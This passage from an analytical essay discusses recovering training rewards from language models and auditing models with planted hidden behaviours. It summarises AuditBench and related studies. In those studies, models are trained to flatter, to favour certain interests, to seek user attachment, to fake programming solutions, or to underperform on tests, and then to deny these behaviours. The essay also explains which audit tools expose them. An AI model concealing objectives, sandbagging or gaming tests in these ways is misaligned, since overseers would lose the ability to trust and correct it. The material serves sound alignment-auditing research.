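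Learning the planner also reduced performance when the agent was flawless. The inferred rewards yielded 98.1 per cent of the maximum when the researchers replaced the network with an exact planner, but 86.9 per cent in the version that learned the planner using known rewards. With the exact planner, however, they yielded less than 9 per cent when an otherwise flawless agent chose with some randomness. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and using what people already know about them.

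An agent's errors can even help an observer who knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational agent walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from its choice which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of competence in a different way, by considering someone who begins by acting badly and improves with experience. It proves that an observer can infer the rewards in some of these settings and that guarantees are impossible in others. The results are theoretical, and they still assume that the learner ends up acting well in some sense. That assumption may suit a person learning to drive better than it suits the cake-eater, who has been tired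 on many evenings without changing what she eats.

### Recovering the reward that trained a language model

Developers often train a language model by rewarding some of its outputs, so they know the reward function exactly. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover such a function from a model's outputs. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, by rewarding text that a classifier judged less toxic. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained model's outputs above those of the original model.

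The recovered functions correctly classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic 84 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85. The reward function used in training scored slightly lower. The scores therefore measure agreement with human labels, and a high score doesn't establish that the researchers recovered the original function.

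Retraining compares the two rewards more directly. Training with the original reward reduced the smaller model's chance of producing toxic text from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent, and training with the recovered reward instead reduced it to 6.2 per cent. For the larger model, the original reward lowered the chance only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so there was little effect for the recovered reward to reproduce.

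Many different reward functions passed these tests. Joselowitz and colleagues saved one after each of 60 rounds of training and compared eight that sorted the sentences about equally well. Some punished toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as a strength, because a user can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable if the aim is to train another model, but the user's choice cannot show what the first model was trained to value.

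Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with the ambiguity by estimating a probability for every reward function of a certain form. They compare an output o⁺ of the trained model with an output o⁻ of the original, and assume that

P(o⁺ is preferred to o⁻) = σ(α θ·Δφ).

Here Δφ is the difference between the features of the two texts, θ gives the weight of each feature in the reward, and σ turns the result into a probability. The number α is fixed in advance and plays the same role as β in the noisy rationality formula. The range of plausible weights should narrow as the auditor adds more pairs of outputs, and Bou and colleagues treat this narrowing as evidence that they are reducing the ambiguity.

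They reduce only the part of it that remains once α is fixed. As with β, reversing the signs of α and the rewards together changes no prediction, and the starting distribution for θ is symmetric around zero. If the auditor thought positive and negative α equally likely, the result would have two equal peaks, one for avoiding toxicity and one for seeking it. More data would narrow both peaks but leave them equally high. The assumption that training improved the model determines the sign of α, and it is safe here because the researchers did the training.

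*IR³* (2026) makes the dependence on the original model explicit. If π₀ is the policy before training and π_E the policy afterwards, the reward for a reply τ to a prompt x is

R(x, τ) = log [π_E(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The method rewards a reply to the extent that training made it more common. If training raised the chance of a particular apology from 1 to 8 per cent, the formula would add log 8, or about 2.1, to the reward for that apology, even if the increase was an accident of training. This resembles reading C, on which the cake-eater wants exactly what she does. The method can still be useful for the paper's purpose, which is to detect models that earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend. The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same policy.

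None of these methods establishes that the trained model has the recovered reward as its goal. A model could become less toxic by learning a list of words to avoid, without any part of it representing toxicity. On the mechanism view, such a model would not want to avoid toxicity, even if the recovered reward function matched the original perfectly. An interpretationist might still say that it wanted to, if that made the best sense of all its behaviour.

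### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Looking inside a model might settle questions that its outputs leave open. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They planted 14 different behaviours in a large language model. One version flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third "secretly wants" users to become attached to it. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with 3,000 example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing how a fictional model behaves. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

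An AI agent acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the target model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without any access to the inside of the model. It wrote many fragments of text and had the target continue them outside the usual chat format, where a model may reveal things it has learned to hide. Tools that used the model's internal activations helped with only one of the four kinds of target:

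| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating replies that reveal nothing | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitating replies that reveal nothing | Changed by less than 1 percentage point |
| Documents | The same, with a penalty for confessing | Down by 3.5 percentage points |
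| Conversations | The same, with a penalty for confessing | Down by 3.8 percentage points |

In some cases an internal tool made a large difference. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when asked about specific laws. On the version in the table's first row, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that splits the model's activations into separate features, because some of the features concerned regulation and led the auditor to ask about it. With a tool that used only the model's outputs, however, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the auditor saw features related to programming competitions but still didn't realise that the model was faking solutions to programming problems.

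These results suggest that current tools can expose relevant information without revealing how to interpret it, much as Armstrong argued about wiring without labels. The results don't refute the mechanism view, which is about what a goal is and doesn't imply that goals are easy to find.

Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective. In a later study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who had access only to outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

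The audits are clearer evidence about the shared-language view. Before the training against confession, the models often admitted their hidden behaviours when asked. Afterwards they confessed much less often, yet all of them still showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model did. A goal variable that relied on what these models said about themselves would therefore have become less accurate while their conduct stayed much the same. The documents, however, give the view some support. Descriptions of a fictional model's conduct were enough to make the real model behave that way when told to act as the fictional one, so the link between words and behaviour was more than superficial.

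Researchers have also given models facts to conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both with and without access to the model's internal activations. In a subtler case from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model always answers as if the user were one particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. These studies test whether a tool can find information that guides a model's replies, but not whether it can tell a goal from a belief.

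The *AuditBench* test doesn't separate goals from habits either. An auditor can correctly report that a model steers conversations towards emotional connection whether the model is pursuing users' attachment or writes warmly only out of habit. Researchers could tell these apart by changing what leads to attachment. If a user said that warm messages put her off and blunt ones won her over, only a model pursuing attachment should become blunt.

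### Why a planted goal may be easier to find

The researchers who plant a behaviour can describe it in a sentence, and the auditor knows there is something to find. A person's goals may not fit into ten short guesses, and nobody knows the true goals to check the guesses against.

Planting a goal in a model can also leave traces unrelated to having that goal. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. On some versions of the model, the auditor discovered this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by making the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because such users had appeared in its training data. The cake-eater doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because she doesn't recite the experiences that gave her a taste for salad.

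The changes inside the model may also be unusually easy to see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on one narrow subject alters a small and interpretable part of its representations. In that study, an AI agent that compared activations from before and after training inferred the subject much better than agents that could only prompt the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the study and warn that a behaviour that emerged more diffusely might be harder to find. The methods for recovering rewards also need outputs from before and after training, but there is no earlier version of the cake-eater, without her goals, to compare her with.

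People are easier to study in one respect, because few of them have been systematically trained to deny what they want, and many will say what they want if asked. But this helps an observer only if their answers are accurate.

### What a good predictor has learned

All these experiments look for a goal in an agent. A world model is a predictor, so it also matters whether accurate prediction leads a network to represent the process that produces what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The network's predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

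They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is easy to calculate from the planet's mass and position with Newton's law. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and in three of the formulas the force didn't depend on distance. They found the correct law when they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

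This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the simplicity view to trained networks, though it isn't evidence against the view itself. Newton's law fits on one line and explains all of the data, yet the network didn't learn it. So even if the shortest full explanation of human behaviour contains people's true goals, a network that predicts behaviour very well may have learned something else.

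Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that the networks instead learn what they need to predict the next move and lose some other information about the board. Two different boards can allow the same next moves. Networks trained to predict moves tended to treat such boards as alike when they learned a new task. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

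These experiments did not test goals, but the same thing could happen in a network trained to predict people's next choices. It might treat two women as alike because both will attend an accounting class tomorrow, although one enjoys the classes and the other only wants the qualification. The researchers' method could reveal this with simulated agents. They could train the network on what a few agents would do after passing the exam, then check whether it applied what it learned to other agents with the same goals or to those with the same timetable. To run this test on real people, someone would first have to decide who had the same goal.

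Other networks may do better. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that built-in biases guide which world models networks of this type learn. The maze experiments fit this pattern, since the network recovered useful rewards only when the researchers supplied known rewards or built in an assumption about competence.

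Language models seem to represent some facts about agents. Researchers look for these representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activations. Suppose that in a story Anna puts a ball in a box and leaves, and Ben then moves it to a drawer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes work by Zhu and colleagues in which probes could separately read where a character like Anna thinks the ball is and where it really is. The results carried over to tasks on which the researchers had not trained the probe, which the overview presents as evidence that the representations influence what the model does. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar representations of true and false beliefs in a model shown characters moving around a grid.

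This supports the view that a predictor can contain agent variables, and that these can differ from its representation of the world. But according to the overview, the representation of a character's belief can shift when researchers reword a prompt in ways that should make no difference, while the representation of what is really the case stays fairly stable. Belief representations are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. On the shared-language view, a word keeps its meaning across contexts, so this instability is a reason to doubt that the view applies, at least to smaller models.

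A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Vafa and colleagues point out that many different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and that results for Othello depend on how the researchers choose to describe the board. If a probe for "wants salad" works, probes for "avoids cake" or "will say she wants salad" might also work.

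Work on desires is at an earlier stage than work on beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) proposes a method for reading characters' beliefs, desires and intentions from a model's activations. One copy of the model reads a dialogue, and a second copy receives the resulting activations and answers questions about the characters. If the answers are correct, the activations must have contained the information.

For beliefs, the experimenters know the correct answer because the story determines what Anna saw. For desires, the answer must come from what the characters say and do, or from an annotator's judgement about them. If a character says she wants salad and the second copy answers "salad", its answer may reflect her desire or only her remark. A dialogue in which she asks for salad and then eats cake would be a better test, but the experimenters would have to decide what she wanted before marking the answer.
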